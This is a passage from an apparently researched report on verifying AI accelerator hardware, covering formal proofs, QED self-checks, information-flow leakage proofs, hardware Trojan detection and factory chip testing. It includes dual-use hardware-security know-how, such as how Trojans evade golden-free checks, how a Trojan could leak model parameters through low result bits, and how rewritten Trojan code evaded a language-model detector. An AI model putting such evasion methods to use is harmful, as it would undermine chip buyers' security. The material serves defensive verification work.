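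These models are specifications reconstructed from outside, and nobody has proved that the GPUs always follow them. Khattak and Mikaitis tried 10⁷ random inputs per ensemble, but 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers alone have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations. After a GitHub user reported a mismatch for extremely small numbers, Khattak and Mikaitis found a rule that their model lacked. NVIDIA's engineers can check the RTL against an internal specification, but a buyer would need both to repeat the check.

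### What Intel proves about its matrix units

Intel has published a fairly detailed account of proving a matrix unit correct. *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Units*, by Morini, Zorn and colleagues, describes comparing the RTL with a C++ reference model that Intel wrote independently of it. A poster on the same project, *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Designs*, reports that a single entry of the result matrix depends on between 146 and 1,090 input bits.

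The team found more than 20 bugs that occur in rare cases, some less than once in 2⁵⁰ random inputs. At one input per tick, finding one of those by random testing would take an average of at least 13 days on a 1 GHz chip, or about 3,600 years in a simulation at 10,000 ticks per second. Once the designers had fixed the bugs, the proofs succeeded in less than 24 hours, so Intel can repeat them whenever the design changes.

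The tools couldn't do this unaided. Commercial equivalence checkers contain special solvers for common multiplier circuits, but these didn't recognise Intel's circuit as a multiplier because it takes one operand three bits at a time, stores some values in advance and switches off some registers to save power. Morini and colleagues had to split the proof into four parts: the encoding of the operand, the table of rows, the circuits that compress the rows, and the final result.

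They also avoided repeating the hard proof for every entry of the matrix by checking only the first entry against the C++ model. Swapping two columns of B and the same two columns of C must also swap those columns of AB + C. The team used this property to compare two copies of the RTL and show that the unit computes every entry of the first row in the same way as the first entry. A similar comparison covered the remaining rows.

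Formal proof is the usual way of signing off floating-point units, according to *Formally verifying graphics fpu an intel® experience*, and Intel has used one such method on its processors for over two decades. *Complexity Conquered* (Saurabh, Dabur and colleagues, 2024) describes how Intel engineers have also applied formal methods to the control logic of the matrix units. These accounts cover blocks rather than whole chips. An arithmetic unit has a precise specification and produces its result after a fixed, fairly short delay. A complete accelerator has firmware, memory traffic and thousands of operations in progress, and its specification runs to many documents.

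### Checking a design against itself

Subhasish Mitra's group at Stanford has developed methods that find many bugs without a full specification. The first, Symbolic QED (quick error detection), is for processors. It divides the registers into two halves and runs every instruction twice, once in each half. If the original adds 2 to register R1, the duplicate adds 2 to R17. The two registers start with the same value, so they must also end with the same value. A model checker searches all short instruction sequences for one that leaves such a pair with different values. A bug that appears only in certain circumstances, such as straight after a particular instruction, can affect only one of the two copies.

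In *Symbolic QED Pre-Silicon Verification for Automotive Microcontroller Cores*, Singh, Devarajegowda and colleagues tried Symbolic QED on commercial designs of about 70,000 gates. According to Ganesan and Nuthakki, it found every recorded bug with 8 to 60 times less effort than the standard process.

The search starts from a known state and covers only a few ticks, so it misses Trojans with long triggers, such as one that fires only after 256 particular instructions. Ganesan and Nuthakki also let the solver choose the starting state, so the search can begin one step before the Trojan fires. Additional constraints prevent false alarms from states that cannot occur, such as the counter at 6. On two open-source processor cores, this version found every simulated Trojan (156 on one core and 195 on the other) in at most two hours. The ordinary version found 15% and 9%, respectively. Comparing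 R1 and R17 exposes only Trojans that change results, because a circuit that copies a key elsewhere leaves the two equal.

A-QED adapts the idea to accelerators. It requires that the same input always gives the same output, whatever came before. *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a design in which four buffers take turns passing on inputs. The designer forgot to connect the fourth buffer to the pause signal. If a pause arrives on that buffer's turn, the buffer drops its input and later sends the next one in its place. A random test might never trigger this bug, but the model checker finds it by looking for two identical inputs with different outputs.

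On a memory controller of about 97,600 gates, A-QED found every bug that simulation had found and 13% more. Each took at most two seconds to find, and setting up the checks took one person-day instead of 30.

A circuit can pass a self-consistency check and still be wrong, if it makes the same mistake every time. The Pentium division bug was an example, since the same operands always gave the same wrong quotient. Singh and colleagues therefore also check that every input gets an output within a set time, and that any single input given straight after reset produces the specified result. Together, the three checks rule out wrong answers, provided the accelerator can always return to its initial state. If some input gave a wrong answer after a long history, the accelerator could be given that input straight after reset, when its answer is known to be right, then returned to its initial state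 and put through the same history. The same input would then give two different answers, contradicting the self-consistency check. The check after reset still needs a specification.

Large designs are still hard to check. NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from NVIDIA, has about 16 million gates in its larger version, and A-QED ran on it for 12 hours without finishing a check. Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, divided it into 89 parts and then found bugs in about a minute each on average. They used designs with known bugs, which is a good way to test bug finding but doesn't prove that a repaired NVDLA is correct. The stronger form of the consistency check finished on only 21 of the 46 parts where it applied. The team had also translated NVDLA into ordinary C by hand, which removed the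 parallelism and pipelining that cause many timing bugs.

The paper gives a maximum design size of over 200 million gates. This figure needs care because the one bug reported in that design was an initialisation error, a type the team looked for with a separate program analyser.

A-QED also assumes that earlier inputs do not affect later results, so it does not cover units that add to a running total or let software change their settings. In *G-QED*, Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction by comparing runs only if the relevant registers hold the same values. They tested 44 designs, and in one industrial project the verification effort fell from 370 person-days to 21. The group's slides, *Quick & Thorough Verification of Processors and Hardware Accelerators*, describe the method as thorough for designs of half a million gates and list designs with millions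 of gates as future work.

### Properties and proofs written by AI

Proofs have been expensive because experts had to write the properties, find the invariants and guide the tools to a result. AI systems now do much of this work. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes an agent that reads an English description, looks up the signals in the design, writes assertions and revises them for up to three rounds using feedback from a commercial formal tool. On a public benchmark, 93.7% of the assertions had valid syntax and 82.0% were functionally correct.

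If a wrong assertion fails, an engineer will look into it. An assertion that describes a bug as intended behaviour is worse because its proof will succeed. This can happen when an AI writes the assertion by reading the RTL. ChatSVA, one of the systems covered in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), is meant to write assertions before any RTL exists, although its formal evaluation still uses RTL as the standard of correctness. SuperSAGA works on finished RTL and needs people to review its verification plans.

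AI has made faster progress on the proofs themselves, where the kernel rejects every mistake. CircuitProver translates a design into Lean by fixed rules, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude then turns an English specification into a theorem and proves it. It proved all 63 designs in its benchmark, in about eight minutes each on average. The model made a large difference, as the system proved only 31 designs with Claude Haiku 4.5 but all 63 with Claude Opus 4.8.

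The designs are small, with 43 lines of source code on average. CircuitProver also proved the correctness of the multipliers and dividers in two open-source processors. These units have between 73 and 377 lines. The longest proof took 49 minutes. The kernel cannot check whether the translation or the theorem is faithful to the original, so Yang and colleagues test both by simulating every input at small bit widths.

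*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small processor taken from theorem to chip layout. Hickey directed a group of AI agents to produce the processor and a compiler in five weeks, and submitted the processor to a shared manufacturing run. The first submission had 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each. Of these, 288 came from designs that the Lean kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from RTL that the agents had written directly. The revised chip has only about 11,000 logic cells. The manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027, so there is no physical chip to test yet.

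### What the proof takes for granted

A specification can contain the same mistake as the design. Intel guards against this by keeping its C++ model independent of the RTL and by checking the arithmetic library the model uses. For small number formats, Intel compares the library's results with those of a second library on every possible input. For common larger formats, it uses equivalence checking against a third library.

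What a proof covers depends just as much on its assumptions about the surroundings. One of Intel's example assertions requires that a valid input never arrive on two ticks in a row. A proof that assumes this does not cover a scheduler that sends inputs back to back. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because they permit no input, which makes every property trivially true. Intel therefore keeps the assumptions in the RTL, where simulations also check them, and confirms that the situations of interest can still occur under them.

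The tool might also be wrong. A counterexample is easy to confirm in a simulator, but users have to trust a solver's report that none exists unless it comes with a certificate that a separate program can check. Lean's built-in solver interface uses such certificates. Large commercial equivalence checkers require more trust because customers cannot inspect their code. Hickey's project used three checkers for different steps, and they twice gave conflicting results, which the agents then reconciled.

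A proof about RTL also doesn't cover most of the steps from RTL to silicon. Equivalence checking can extend it to the netlist, and separate tools compare the netlist with the layout. The foundry then manufactures the chip. The proof assumes that every signal is a clean 0 or 1 that arrives before the next clock tick, but a manufactured chip may have a broken wire or a transistor that is too slow. Hickey lists semiconductor physics as a field outside the proof.

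Outsiders cannot always repeat a proof. Hickey has published the files, and anyone can rerun the proof of each theorem with one command. But Intel's arithmetic library is not available outside the company, so a customer has to trust Intel that the proof succeeded and that it applied to the RTL of the chip they bought.

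## Can a proof rule out leaks and hidden circuits in a design?

A correctness proof does not establish whether a chip leaks secret data. A single run can expose a wrong answer, but detecting a leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret.

In a chip with memory, non-interference, written O(p, s) = O(p, s′) earlier, must hold on every tick. If two runs start from the same state and receive the same public inputs on every tick, the observer must see the same signals on every tick, whatever the secrets are. A result that arrives one tick later in one run than in the other breaks this rule even if its value is right.

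### Two copies, or one copy with labels

Self-composition is the direct way to check non-interference. A tool joins two copies of the design, feeds both the same public inputs and lets their secrets take any values. A solver then searches for a case in which the observer's signals differ between the copies. If it finds one, it returns the two secrets and the public inputs that distinguish them. If it proves that none exists, the design does not leak the secrets to that observer. But the model has twice as many registers, and the solver has to find, without guidance, the relations between the two copies' states that keep the observer's signals equal.

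Taint tracking needs only one copy of the design. It gives each signal an extra bit, the taint, which records whether a secret may have influenced the signal, and it adds logic that passes taints from gate to gate. A crude rule taints a gate's output whenever either input is tainted. For an AND gate with a secret input a and a public input b, this rule raises a false alarm when b is 0, because the output is then 0 whatever a is. A more exact rule for AND gates taints the output only if both inputs are tainted, or if one is tainted and the other is 1.

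Exact rules for single gates can still raise false alarms in a larger circuit. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example y = (c AND d) AND (NOT c AND d), where c is secret. The output y is always 0, so it cannot reveal c. But when d is 1, c determines the output of both inner gates, so both carry a taint and the outer gate passes it on to y.

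Taint tracking marks every signal that a secret affects as tainted, but it may also mark signals that no secret affects. If the signals an observer can see stay untainted throughout a simulated run, a different secret would not have changed them, given the same public inputs. Engineers still have to choose those public inputs, as in any simulation.

On Mega-BOOM, an open-source processor of 136,000 cells, Fan and colleagues found that the extra logic added by the leading tool, CellIFT, made the design 5.8 times as large and simulation 144 times slower. Their own tool starts with crude rules and refines only those that cause false alarms. Across six processors, this cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times.

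### A multiplier that skips zeros

In this example, the multiplier described earlier takes one tick when an operand is zero and eight otherwise. It sets a signal called `done` to 1 when the product is ready. The observer can see `done` but not the product. One operand is a public weight, 3, and the other is a secret activation.

A tool that joins two copies of this multiplier might try the secrets 0 and 5. After one tick, `done` is 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, which is a counterexample. Someone who watches `done` can tell which activations are zero, and someone who can time only a whole batch can still work out how many are zero. If the multiplier handles 64 activations in turn and no weight is zero, the batch takes 512 − 7z ticks, where z is the number of zero activations, so a total of 400 ticks means that 16 activations are zero.

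The fix is to wait eight ticks every time, and induction can prove it works. Engineers divide the registers into control registers, such as the tick counter and `done`, and data registers, which hold the operands and partial products. The solver assumes the two copies agree on the control registers but can hold any values in the data registers. In the repaired design, the counter's next value depends only on control signals, so the copies also agree on the next tick and every later tick. In the original design, the next value of `done` depends on whether a data register contains zero, so the proof fails immediately.

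### Checking every program an attacker could run

Processors are harder to check because an attacker can choose the program. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) introduced unique program execution checking (UPEC), which leaves the program unspecified so that the solver covers every possible program. UPEC compares two copies of the processor that differ only in the contents of one protected memory location, which are the secret. A proof that every program runs identically on both copies shows that no program can learn the secret.

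UPEC was a response to Meltdown, an attack in which a program tries to read a protected memory location. The processor cancels the forbidden instruction, but it may already have used the secret value to fetch something into its cache, and the program can detect that change by timing later reads. Fadiheh and colleagues added a weakness of this kind to one version of RocketChip, a small open-source processor, and a different timing leak to another. Both altered designs passed all the functional tests supplied with the processor's development framework. UPEC found the first sign of each leak in about a minute, and took at most 18 minutes to find a form of the leak that a program could observe.

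Proving the original RocketChip secure took more work. When the secret was only in main memory, the proof took 35 minutes of solver time and five hours of engineers' work. When the cache also held a copy, the secret reached 23 internal registers, and proving that it could go no further took three hours of computing and ten person-days. The proofs assume that the cache works correctly and that the operating system does not itself leak the secret. UPEC also found a real bug in RocketChip's memory protection.

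Often a program is supposed to compute with secrets, and the worry is only that its timing will reveal them. Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023) extended UPEC to this case in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, using the division into control and data registers described above. On a circuit for the hash function SHA-512, they began by treating all 37 internal signals as control. In the first counterexample, the input text reached two buffers. These hold intermediate results, so they reclassified the buffers as data and tried again. After several rounds, only five control signals remained and the proof succeeded. Someone with some experience can complete the whole procedure in under an hour. If an engineer wrongly classifies a control signal as data, the proof doesn't falsely succeed, because the difference eventually reaches an output that must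 be equal.

| Design | Register bits | Time per proof | Does timing depend on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 circuit | 2,162 | Under 1 second | No |
| BasicRSA encryption circuit | 532 | Under 1 second | Yes, including on the key |
| Ibex processor in its fixed-timing mode | 1,021 | 4 minutes on average | Only for misaligned memory accesses |
| CVA6 processor | 682,849 | 96 minutes on average | Yes, for division, branches and some memory accesses |
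| BOOM processor, integer part | Over 500,000 in the whole processor | 5 seconds | Yes, for division and branches, but not for other arithmetic |

The Ibex result was unexpected because engineers had already verified the processor extensively, and it has a mode meant to make all timing independent of data. The processor still splits a misaligned memory access into two requests in that mode.

Some of the first proofs took more than 20 hours. Deutschmann and colleagues got the time down to five seconds for BOOM by checking a single tick and leaving out the insides of complex parts such as the caches. The proof can soundly assume that a removed part returns the same outputs to both copies, because it requires both copies to send that part the same inputs. But the team did not examine BOOM's memory instructions, so their proof covers arithmetic rather than the whole processor. They also found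 that floating-point instructions, whose timing was mostly fine, leave an exception flag in a status register that later code could read.

Much of the human effort goes into finding facts that keep the two copies in step, and language models can now suggest them. Dai, Gao and colleagues' *SLED-IFV* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to propose how to split a proof and a solver to check every part. On Ibex, an ordinary proof attempt had not finished after 12 hours, but the proof took 56 seconds with the suggested facts. The system completed proofs for all nine test designs, up to 603 times faster than before in solver time. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false claim pass. The system also checks a deliberately leaky version of each design, which must fail the check.

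### Finding a Trojan without a clean copy

Comparing two copies of a design can also expose a hidden circuit. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither a trusted version of the design nor a specification of what it computes. The method assumes that an accelerator's result for one input does not depend on any earlier or later input. The paper calls such accelerators non-interfering, but this property is different from the non-interference of secrets. A-QED, the self-consistency check for accelerators, relies on the same assumption.

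A Trojan with a sequential trigger violates it, because the same input gives one result before the trigger and another afterwards. The method looks for this difference as follows:

1. Give two copies of the design the same inputs, but let the solver choose their starting states freely.
2. List all registers and outputs that the inputs can affect within one tick, and prove that they are equal in both copies after that tick.
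3. Assume that those signals are equal, list everything they can affect one tick later, and prove that it is equal too. Repeat until no new signals appear.
4. Flag any register or output that never appeared on a list.

As in Ganesan and Nuthakki's search, the solver can choose the starting state, so it doesn't have to work through the inputs that lead up to the trigger. It can start one copy with its Trojan about to act and the other with its Trojan dormant. A trigger is therefore no harder to find when it takes a trillion inputs instead of three.

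One benchmark is a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, with a Trojan that counts from 0 after a reset. When the highest bit of its 4-bit counter is 1, the Trojan flips the last bit of the encrypted output. The solver can encrypt the same text in both copies of the circuit, with the counter starting at 8 in one and at 0 in the other. The outputs then differ in one bit, and the property for that step fails.

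Another Trojan activates after the chip receives four particular texts in order, then moves key bits through a shift register so that the chip's power use reveals them. The RTL does not describe power, but it contains the shift register, whose contents differ between the copies. The method can therefore catch a Trojan that leaks through a physical side channel if the Trojan uses a register to leak.

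Duque Antón and colleagues tested 28 infected designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware Trojan benchmarks. Twenty-five were AES circuits and three were circuits for RSA, another encryption method. The method detected all 28 Trojans: 23 with the first property, four with later ones, and one because its registers never appeared on a list. Each property took one to three seconds to check. The clean AES designs produced no false alarms, the RSA designs produced two, and a serial-port circuit, tested separately, produced three.

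When an alarm looks false, an engineer examines the counterexample. If the behaviour seems harmless, the engineer tells the solver to assume that the signal involved is equal in both copies of the design. The guarantee then depends on the engineer's judgement. Someone who disguised a trigger as ordinary bookkeeping might get it accepted this way, and the rest of the proof would still succeed.

A more basic gap is that the method does not cover combinational triggers, so Duque Antón and colleagues left out three benchmarks. In the earlier Trojan line, `assign q = d ^ (a == K);`, both copies receive the same `a`, so either both flip the data bit or neither does, and the check passes. A malicious designer who expected this check could choose a wide combinational trigger, and the examiner would then need a specification and a correctness proof to catch it. HAMLOCK's hardware Trojan, which reacts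 to unusual neuron values in the image being processed, could also pass the check for the same reason.

### Which parts of a GPU or TPU qualify

The accelerators in these benchmarks are encryption circuits. Some parts of an AI accelerator behave similarly, but many are meant to keep state from earlier operations.

| Part | Does its behaviour depend only on the current input? | What both copies would have to share |
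|---|---|---|
| Dot-product unit that receives the running total as an input | Yes | Nothing else |
| Matrix unit that stores weights | No, it uses weights loaded earlier | The weights |
| Accumulator | No, it adds to earlier results | The running total |
| Cache | The value returned should not depend on history, but its timing does | The cache contents and replacement state |
| Scheduler | No, it chooses among waiting tasks | The queues and priorities |
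| Registers and shared on-chip memory | No, they return what a program stored | The stored data |
| Firmware processor | No | The program and its entire state |

Google's TPUs, for example, hold weights in the matrix unit while activations stream through. Two copies with different weights give different products, so the check would immediately report a difference. An engineer can require the weights to be equal, but the check would then miss any Trojan triggered by a particular set of weights, because it would activate in both copies. The more state the copies have to share, the fewer triggers the proof can exclude, and it excludes none if they share all of it. Duque Antón and colleagues leave processors and other designs of this kind to future work. G-QED has a similar limit, because someone has to decide which registers must match.

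Shared memory can also leak information. Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023), in *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, studied small chips that have no cache and run two programs in turns. An attacker's program can tell a data-copying unit to access memory and then start a timer. The victim's memory accesses slow the copying, which delays the timer. The attacker's program later reads the timer to learn how busy the victim was. Using their method on the open-source chip Pulpissimo, they found a new version of the attack that uses an accelerator and a memory instead of a timer. After changing the design, they proved that this class of leak was gone.

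The proof assumes that programs take turns on a single core. A GPU has hundreds of processors that run at once and share a cache and external memory. If two customers share those resources, one customer's traffic will normally affect the other's timing. Non-interference is then false for the chip as designed, so no technique can prove it. The maker would have to divide the resources between customers, or the operator could give each customer a whole chip.

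### One missing check in NVDLA

Security faults in accelerators can be much simpler than this. The case study in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* used language-model agents to examine the module that receives configuration commands for NVIDIA's NVDLA. Each command consists of 32 bits of data, a 16-bit address and two flags, none of which identifies the sender. The module's ready signal is permanently 1, so it accepts every command.

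The agents identified what needed protection, described the threat and wrote a simulation with 31 commands. Thirty of them (29 writes and one read) reached the accelerator's internal units, including those that control access to memory. The remaining command went to an unused address, which the testbench did not monitor.

All 30 security violations that the testbench counted come from the same missing check. The survey limits its conclusion to this module, since another part of the chip may block untrusted commands before they reach it. Simulating 31 commands would usually be weak evidence about other commands, but this result is fairly general because the command format doesn't identify the sender, so the module can't treat senders differently.

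The survey recommends filtering commands upstream, adding the sender's identity to them, or accepting them only after an authorisation check. A two-copy proof could then test the repair, with the untrusted commands in place of the secrets and the memory settings in place of the signals the observer sees.

### Detectors that learn from examples

A proof takes time and requires the RTL and a precise property, while a learned detector needs only the code or netlist and gives an answer within seconds or minutes. PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, gives a language model at most a few examples and asks it whether a piece of RTL contains a Trojan. On public benchmarks, PEARL reached up to 97% accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with DeepSeek-V2, according to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*. Both models are now old. A newer detector,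 TrojanLoC, scores 99% on a measure that accounts for both missed Trojans and false alarms, according to the review *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026).

Because Trojans are rare, a detector that scores 97% can still be wrong about most of the blocks it flags. Suppose an accelerator has 1,000 blocks, one of which contains a Trojan, and the detector misses 3% of Trojans and wrongly flags 3% of clean blocks. It will flag about 30 clean blocks and, with 97% probability, the one with the Trojan, so only about one flag in 32 is correct. A program that called every block clean would be 99.9% accurate on this chip but would miss the Trojan.

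The detector is still useful in this example. A randomly chosen block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the Trojan before the test, and about a 1 in 32,000 chance if the detector passes it. Engineers can also examine the 31 flagged blocks far more easily than all 1,000. But these figures assume that the Trojan resembles those in the benchmarks. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) warns that detectors trained on small circuits may do worse on large ones, and that dividing a large design into pieces can cut the path between a Trojan's trigger and its payload.

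An attacker can also rewrite a Trojan until the detector misses it. In *TrojanWhisper* (2024), GPT-4o found every Trojan in the original code but only 85.7% after the researchers altered the code. Gemini 1.5 Pro still found them all. Neither test involved an attacker who kept trying against the same detector. With enough attempts, attackers could end up delivering only the kind of Trojan that the detector misses, which made up 3% in the example.

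Knowing how a proof works doesn't help an attacker in the same way. A Trojan can get past the golden-free check only by falling outside the check's stated assumptions, as a combinational trigger does. A buyer can read those assumptions and cover the gaps with other checks, whereas nobody can list in advance which Trojans a learned detector will miss. The two methods also work well together, with a detector choosing suspicious blocks and a solver examining them.

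### What a leakage proof leaves out

Some outputs have to depend on secrets, as a language model's answers depend on its parameters and an encrypted message depends on the key. Engineers therefore exempt such outputs from the non-interference check, so a Trojan could leak secrets through them without failing it. For example, it could replace the lowest bit of each numerical result with one bit of the model's parameters, and the change would look like rounding error. At a billion results per second, this would leak 125 megabytes per second.

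A correctness proof can rule out leaks through a chip's results if the specification fixes every bit of them. A design could use any choice the specification leaves open to leak data, and NVIDIA's public manual does not fix every bit of the result for its Tensor Cores. *Granite* (2026) proves correctness and the absence of leaks together, while still letting a specification leave some choices open. Its machine-checked proof extends from a compiled encryption program down to the RTL of a processor.

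The engineer also has to list everything the observer can see, and most of these proofs model only bits and clock ticks. A multiplier that always takes eight ticks can still draw more power for some operands than for others. If the chip slows its clock when it gets hot, this difference in power can become a difference in running time that a model counting ticks doesn't show.

Formal tools can account for some physical leakage if they are given a model of it. *aLEAKator* (2025) checks encryption hardware and software that use masking, which splits each secret into random parts so that no single part reveals it. It assumes an attacker can probe individual wires. Programs in which it found leaks also leaked in practice, and the corrected versions that passed its checks showed no leakage in measurements. These results are encouraging, but an accelerator's matrix units don't normally use masking,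 and only measurements on a real chip can show whether the leakage model is accurate.

Like correctness proofs, all these proofs apply only to the design files. Equivalence checking can extend a timing result to the netlist, because a circuit with the same outputs on every tick also has the same timing in ticks. But if the foundry adds a Trojan, the files don't change, so every proof about them still succeeds.

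## What do factory tests of finished chips detect?

Factory tests check every manufactured chip, so they can find broken wires and other defects that are not in the design files. A tester sends electrical signals into each chip and compares the responses with those software computed from the netlist. Because the netlist is the reference, the tests cannot find mistakes in the design, such as the Pentium division bug.

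### From the wafer to a working system

Testing starts on the wafer. The tester supplies power and test signals through fine needles that touch a die's contacts. Rejecting bad dies at this stage matters a lot for accelerators because one bad part can ruin a whole package. If a package has ten parts and each has a 99% chance of being good, only about 90% of packages have no bad parts. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*, the stacked memory can account for over half of a package's cost, so a bad processor die may waste parts that cost more than it does.

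After packaging, the final test repeats many of these checks and also tests the connections between dies. Burn-in then runs the chip at a higher voltage and temperature than normal, so that weak parts fail at the factory instead of during their first months in a server. A manager at the packaging company Amkor, interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*, calls burn-in crucial for every new manufacturing process.

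In a system-level test, engineers put the chip on a board with memory and software and run real workloads. IBM, for example, runs language models at altered voltages and temperatures and checks the results bit by bit. System-level tests can expose defects that appear only when several parts of the chip are busy at once. But *ITHICA* (2026) points out that these functional tests lack a good coverage measure that engineers can compute for a large chip, so it is hard to know how thorough they are.

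Slides from TestConX (2026), a conference on chip testing, show only wafer and final tests for high-performance chips in 2000, with system-level test and routine burn-in added later. Test time is the main constraint. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical. Accelerators sometimes get much longer tests, and Electronic Design's *System-Level Test for Next-Generation AI and HPC Devices* mentions sequences of 30 minutes to more than two hours.

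### Reaching the inside of the chip

A tester can touch only a chip's outer contacts, and most gates lie behind many layers of registers. Designers therefore add scan chains. They put a switch in front of each flip-flop, which normally takes its next value from the surrounding logic. In scan mode, it takes the value of the previous flip-flop in the chain instead. A test then works as follows:

1. Switch to scan mode and shift in a chosen pattern, one bit per tick.
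2. Switch to normal mode for one tick, so that the gates process the pattern and the flip-flops capture the results.
3. Switch back to scan mode and shift out the results, while the next pattern moves in.
4. Compare the results with the expected ones.

Loading a pattern into a chain of 1,000 flip-flops takes about 1,000 clock ticks, but it lets the tester put the chip into almost any state directly, without finding a series of inputs that leads there.

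Engineers choose the test patterns by listing simple faults that might occur and finding a pattern that would reveal each one. The most common fault model is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire always carries 0 or always carries 1.

Suppose a circuit computes y = (a AND b) OR c, and the output of its AND gate, w, is stuck at 0. The fault has no effect unless w should be 1, so the test needs a = 1 and b = 1. The effect also has to reach the output. If c is 1, y is 1 whatever w is, so the test needs c = 0. With these inputs, a good circuit outputs 1 and the faulty one outputs 0.

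The same pattern also reveals a, b or y stuck at 0. The circuit has five wires and therefore ten possible stuck-at faults, and four patterns are enough to detect them all.

| a, b, c | Correct y | Faults not detected by an earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | a, b, w or y stuck at 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | a, c, w or y stuck at 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | b stuck at 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | c stuck at 0 |

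Fault coverage is the share of listed faults that the patterns detect, so the first three patterns give 90% and all four give 100%.

Automatic test-pattern generation (ATPG) software does this for whole chips. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines a function I_f(x) that is 1 if pattern x makes at least one output bit differ between the good circuit and the circuit with fault f, and 0 otherwise. The software looks for an x with I_f(x) = 1. Sometimes no such pattern exists, and a SAT solver can prove that the fault is untestable.

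Early test patterns each catch many faults, but catching the last few faults takes many patterns. In a multiply-accumulate cell of NVIDIA's NVDLA, the last 1% of faults took 71.8% of the patterns. Li and colleagues treat each input bit as a probability and adjust all the probabilities gradually, much as training adjusts a neural network. On hard-to-detect faults, this method needed 27.3% fewer patterns on average than a leading commercial tool.

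A chip can also generate test patterns itself, a method called built-in self-test. A shift register with feedback feeds the logic a repeatable series of random-looking bits. Another register compresses the responses into a signature, typically 16 to 64 bits long, and the chip passes if this matches the signature computed in advance. Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara (2005), in *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*, put the probability that a faulty chip produces the right signature by chance at about 2⁻ᵏ for k bits, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits. The more serious weakness is that random patterns seldom create the unusual conditions needed to reveal some faults. Mitra and colleagues list long test times and low coverage among the drawbacks.

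### Slow wires and defects inside cells

A chip can pass every stuck-at test and still be too slow. To check whether w rises from 0 to 1 in time, a tester applies a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and then changes a to 1. The output y should also rise to 1, and a flip-flop records y one normal clock tick after the change. If the flip-flop records 0, something on the path from a through w to y is too slow.

This test can miss a small delay. At 1 GHz, a clock cycle lasts one nanosecond. A defect that adds 0.1 nanoseconds causes no error on a path that takes 0.6 nanoseconds, but it does on one that takes 0.95. Testing the longest path through each gate would help, but Mitra and colleagues note that which path is longest can change with the voltage.

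Stuck-at and delay faults are usually on the wires between standard cells, but defects also occur inside the cells. A multiplexer, for example, outputs the data input chosen by its select signal. A defect could connect the select signal to the unselected data input. Ordinary ATPG software can leave that input at any value, so it may never create the conflict that would expose the defect. Cell-aware testing simulates possible shorts and breaks in each cell's layout and derives patterns that detect them.

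Electronic Design's *Reducing Defect Rates With Cell-Aware Testing* describes a trial on 800,000 AMD notebook processors from the 32 nm generation. Cell-aware patterns found defects in an additional 885 chips per million that had passed the existing wafer tests. The team packaged 446 of the rejected chips. All of them passed the usual final test, but system-level testing confirmed that 72% had a defective core.

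### How many bad chips pass

T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown published a simple estimate in 1981. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each of which occurs independently with probability p. The yield Y, the share of manufactured chips that are good, is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tests detect m of the n faults, the fault coverage T is m/n. A chip that passes has none of those m faults, but it may have any of the other n − m. The probability that it has none of these either is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, which equals Y^(1−T). The share of passing chips that are bad is therefore:

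D = 1 − Y^(1−T)

The table gives the approximate number of bad chips per million that pass.

| Yield | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage | 99.99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 50% | 6,900 | 690 | 69 |
| 90% | 1,050 | 105 | 11 |

Tahoori's 2010 lecture *Quality models and Yield analysis* gives fewer than 200 bad chips per million as a typical industry claim. Under the formula, meeting that claim at a yield of 50% requires coverage of about 99.97%.

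Real defects tend to cluster, so a bad chip often has several faults, and the tests reject it if they catch any one of them. This makes the formula too pessimistic. The formula also assumes that every defect behaves like a fault on the list, which is a bigger problem. Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults a grossly inaccurate description of real defects. They also cite an estimate that, for defects that do not depend on timing, over 90% of detections have nothing to do with the particular 0s and 1s that the fault model required. Those detections were luck, and a higher coverage figure doesn't guarantee more of them. Google finds about 5,000 defective chips per million over their lifetimes, at least ten times the industry's target, although some of those defects develop only in service.

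The formula also assumes that the test equipment works. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the effect of faults in the self-test circuits themselves. In their example, the yield is 90%, the self-test takes up 5% of the chip, and coverage is 95% if the self-test works but 40% if it doesn't. Allowing for this raises the number of bad chips that pass from 5,254 to 5,569 per million, which is a fairly small effect compared with the doubts about the fault model.

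### Thousands of cores and stacks of memory

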